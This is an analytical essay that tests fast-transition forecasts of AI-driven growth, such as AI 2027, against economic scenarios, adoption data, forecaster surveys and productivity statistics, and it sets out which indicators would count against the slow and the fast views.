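*AI 2027* is the best-known description of a fast transition to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in 2025.

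## Checking the estimates against present data and forecasts

Most estimates of very fast growth describe an economy after full automation, so slow growth today is not evidence against them. Present data can test a claim about pace only if the claim also gives a date, as *AI 2027* does. To test such a claim, we can work out what we should see early on if it is true, check that forecasts of slower change imply something different, and then compare both with the data.

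The second step is easy to skip. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists eleven predictions about rapid AI adoption, each with an indicator, a data source and a result that would refute it, which is good practice. But as early evidence for one prediction, it cites slower wage growth in AI-exposed occupations between 2019 and 2023. ChatGPT only came out in November 2022, so something else could easily have caused most of the slowdown.

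### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published a model that makes this kind of test possible. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030. They give no probabilities. In their model, AI raises productivity by roughly

0.6 × reach × use × gain

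where 0.6 is labor's share of income, reach is the share of people's work that AI could help with, and use is the share of that work in which people actually use it. The gain is the natural logarithm of the increase in productivity where they do.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use in 2030 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Increase in productivity where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
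| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

These are continuous rates, so a rate of 15.4% gives a doubling time of 4.5 years. This rate is only about half the threshold for explosive growth. The model leaves out advances in robotics, and research feedback adds almost nothing because physical tasks limit the pace of research. Most of the extra output in the extreme scenario comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. If capital were harder to add, the gain in output could be 21% instead of 32%.

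The 15% growth rate also applies only to a transition period. Reach and use follow S-shaped curves, and if the extreme scenario's curves continued, the share of work done with AI would rise by 13 percentage points in 2029, 12 in 2030 and 9 in 2031. The boost from automating new tasks would soon shrink, so growth could not stay this high without another change, such as capable robots.

*What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's guide to the model for general readers, reports that some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technology. In Jones's own projections with Tonetti, growth reaches only about 3% by 2080 if automation continues at its past pace. The two models' results differ mostly because they assume machines take over tasks at different speeds.

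### What should be visible by now

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14% of people's work and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. According to the formula, AI had by then raised productivity by 0.25% to 0.4%, too little to detect in national statistics. The next table extends their curves from that point.

| Share of all work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
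|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

No survey could reliably distinguish 1.6% from 2.6%, especially as the starting figure is a rough estimate. By the start of 2028, the extreme figure would be more than three times the modest one, and productivity would be about 2.7% higher than without AI in the extreme scenario, compared with 0.4% in the modest one. All three scenarios imply ordinary growth figures in 2026, so such figures give neither side much support.

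### The latest indicators

For US output and productivity, the table below uses the modest and extreme scenarios as the slow and fast views. The other rows use estimates from earlier sections.

| Indicator | Latest figure | Doubling time | Slow view | Fast view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output | 2.4% growth a year, 2021–2025 | 29 years | 2.4% growth in 2030 | 15% growth in 2030 |
| US output per hour | 2.2% growth a year in this business cycle | 32 years | Growth rises by less than half a point | Growth rises above 15% |
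| World robot stock | About 500,000 industrial robots sold a year | 6 years | Perhaps a million sold in 2030 | Stock doubles in about a year once robots build robots |
| US electricity generation | Growth slightly above average | Decades | Little change | Doubles about four years after full automation |
| Computing power of leading AI companies | Three- to fourfold growth a year | 6 to 8 months | Growth soon slows | Growth continues for years |

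The last row is the only one with a doubling time of less than a year, and its gap with the other rows can't last long. The same companies' revenue has been growing even faster. If that revenue started at a thousandth of world output and quadrupled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in five years. Either growth in AI revenue slows sharply within a few years or the output figures change dramatically.

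The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve US indicators of explosive growth, some of them from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, two gave strong evidence of such growth, three gave mild evidence and seven, including output and productivity growth, gave none.

The word "strong" is misleading. The lab's researchers simulate the range of values each indicator would take if it had stayed around its 2010 level. They call the evidence mild if the actual value is above 80% of the simulated values and strong if it is above 95%. Even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve indicators would probably pass the lower threshold by chance. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business assets that consists of software and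 research. Both have been rising for a long time, and under this method the continuation of an old trend counts as evidence.

A more useful indicator for the industrial explosion is the share of a product's price that goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier down the chain. If machines alone made electronics, as well as the machines and materials needed to produce them, the share would be 100%. In electronics, the share has been flat or falling slightly, so there is no sign yet of factories that reproduce themselves without workers.

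Interest rates depend on expectations, so they could change before output does. In Hanson's model of saving, people who expected to become 15% richer each year for a decade would demand a real return of about 18%. Ten-year real rates are somewhat high but within their historical range, so investors as a group evidently don't expect such growth, or don't expect to share in it. But people who thought AI would take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down.

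### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. They forecast US growth overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030.

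In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do nearly all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

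| Median forecast of annual growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Most respondents therefore expect modest growth even if AI advances rapidly. At the highest median in the table, 5.3%, the economy would take more than 13 years to double. Economists most often explained their forecasts by citing slow adoption, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

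Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. This counts against the claim by 80,000 Hours and Binder that people who predict slow growth mostly doubt that full automation will happen, but it doesn't refute the claim, because the rapid scenario still leaves some tasks to people.

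Even so, the economists' forecast is surprisingly low. It implies that rapid AI would make the US economy only 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. Under the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.3, automating about 15% of the remaining human tasks would be enough to produce that gain. But in the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. The forecast is plausible only if companies or governments would leave most of this ability unused for two decades, or if something else would go badly wrong.

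Extreme outcomes can also have little effect on a median. Someone who gave 15.4% growth a probability of 14%, and 2.4% growth the remaining 86%, would have a median forecast of 2.4% but an average forecast of 4.2%. The economists don't hold this view, since they expect only 3.3% in the rapid scenario, but the overall figure of 2.5% is compatible with a serious chance of very fast growth. Karger and colleagues also capped the combined distributions at 10% growth, and the AI experts' 90th percentile reached the cap. The survey is therefore little help in estimating the chance of 30% growth.

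Growth forecasts may depend as much on how people are asked as on who is asked. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they ran the answers through their model, the median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030. In the other survey, the public forecast growth directly and expected 2.4% over the five years to 2029. The periods and samples differ, but many people probably haven't connected what they expect from AI with what they expect from the economy.

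In a July 2026 statement that sounds very different from these forecasts, more than 200 economists and AI researchers warned that AI could bring a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. They called for research and new institutions to prepare for it. The signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios reported that within days the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, including Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right.

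The statement describes what AI "may" and "could" do, so it isn't a forecast of fast growth. One signatory, Daron Acemoglu, estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, according to Karger and colleagues. An economist who gives rapid AI progress a 14% chance can sign the statement and forecast growth of 2.5% without contradiction.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

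The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use the products, and reorganizing companies and laws around them. A better AI model directly speeds up only the first.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with a motor. The large gains came decades later, when they rebuilt factories around many small motors and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Developers of driverless cars, for example, have to learn about rare accidents on real roads, and they can't gather that experience much faster than the cars can safely drive.

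Slow adoption could remove about two-thirds of the productivity gain in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. Under their formula, AI would raise productivity by 14% by 2030 in that scenario, but by only about 5% if AI had the same capabilities and were used only as much as in the modest scenario. Modest capabilities with extreme use would raise productivity by only about 2%, so capability makes a larger difference than adoption in these scenarios.

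Recent data on adoption give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025. The Stanford lab reports that AI use has generally risen, but that some recent workplace surveys show a decline. In September, Nolan (2026) also noted in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that businesses were spending less on AI, though lower prices could also explain the drop. In a survey of firms in four countries, robots and driverless vehicles had some of the largest gaps between present use and the use firms expected in three years.

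The strongest evidence on the other side concerns young workers. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. By August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab put the gap at 19%. If AI caused this gap, some employers have reorganized within about three years. But a study in Denmark found similar declines whether or not a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, and another study attributes the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Among workers of all ages, the difference between these occupations is small.

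The argument also has an important exception, because an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganize. The experiments in TasteVal suggest that the models are already useful for this. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore hold back a software intelligence explosion mainly by reducing the revenue that pays for chips.

### Noise, delays and construction booms

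Productivity figures for the same quarter can support very different views of how fast growth is. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave growth in US output per hour as 4.9% for the third quarter of 2025, at an annual rate. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* put the rise from a year earlier at 1.9%. Output per hour would double in 14 years at the first rate and in 37 years at the second. Batten also calculates that productivity had grown by 2.7% a year since early 2023, which is better evidence of an improvement but doesn't show that AI caused it.

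Official figures can also change long after the event. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later found that people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated in six consecutive quarters, starting in spring 2024. The output estimates didn't change, so productivity had been higher than first reported. If growth were accelerating quickly, a delay this long could take up much of the time governments might have to respond usefully.

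Building data centers also raises GDP, even if nobody ever uses them. If investment in them rises from 1% to 2% of output in a year, growth that year is up to one percentage point higher, depending on how much of the spending goes to imports. If investment then stays at 2%, it adds nothing to growth the next year. Such a boom looks like the beginning of acceleration but involves no feedback. It should be possible to tell the two apart once investment levels off, since only useful AI would keep raising productivity in the industries that buy it. Korinek and colleagues leave the direct effect of data-center spending on demand out of their model, so US growth could exceed their modest scenario for a while even if AI is no more useful than that scenario assumes.

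### What would count against each view

People who expect slow change would have reason to reconsider if AI takes part in 7% or more of all work by early 2028, or if output per hour grows by more than 4% a year for several years after data-center investment has stopped rising. The clearest warning of the industrial explosion would be robot sales that double every year while the electronics industry pays a shrinking share of its revenue to workers, including those at its suppliers.

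If AI still takes part in only about 3% of work in early 2029, the forecast that it will transform the US economy by 2030 will be much more doubtful. The low figure would also be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument if AI could by then do most office jobs cheaply and reliably. Their argument would look much weaker if large employers handed whole departments to AI within a year or two of a capable system's release, or if new companies with hardly any staff took those employers' customers.

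One way to test whether AI research speeds itself up is to compare how quickly software efficiency doubles before and after AI takes over nearly all the research at a leading company, allowing for any new chips. If the doublings came no faster after several years, a software intelligence explosion would be very unlikely. If each doubling came sooner than the last, AI research would be speeding itself up even if GDP were still growing at 2.5%, so GDP can't settle the question. Outsiders could check the results only if companies published these measurements.
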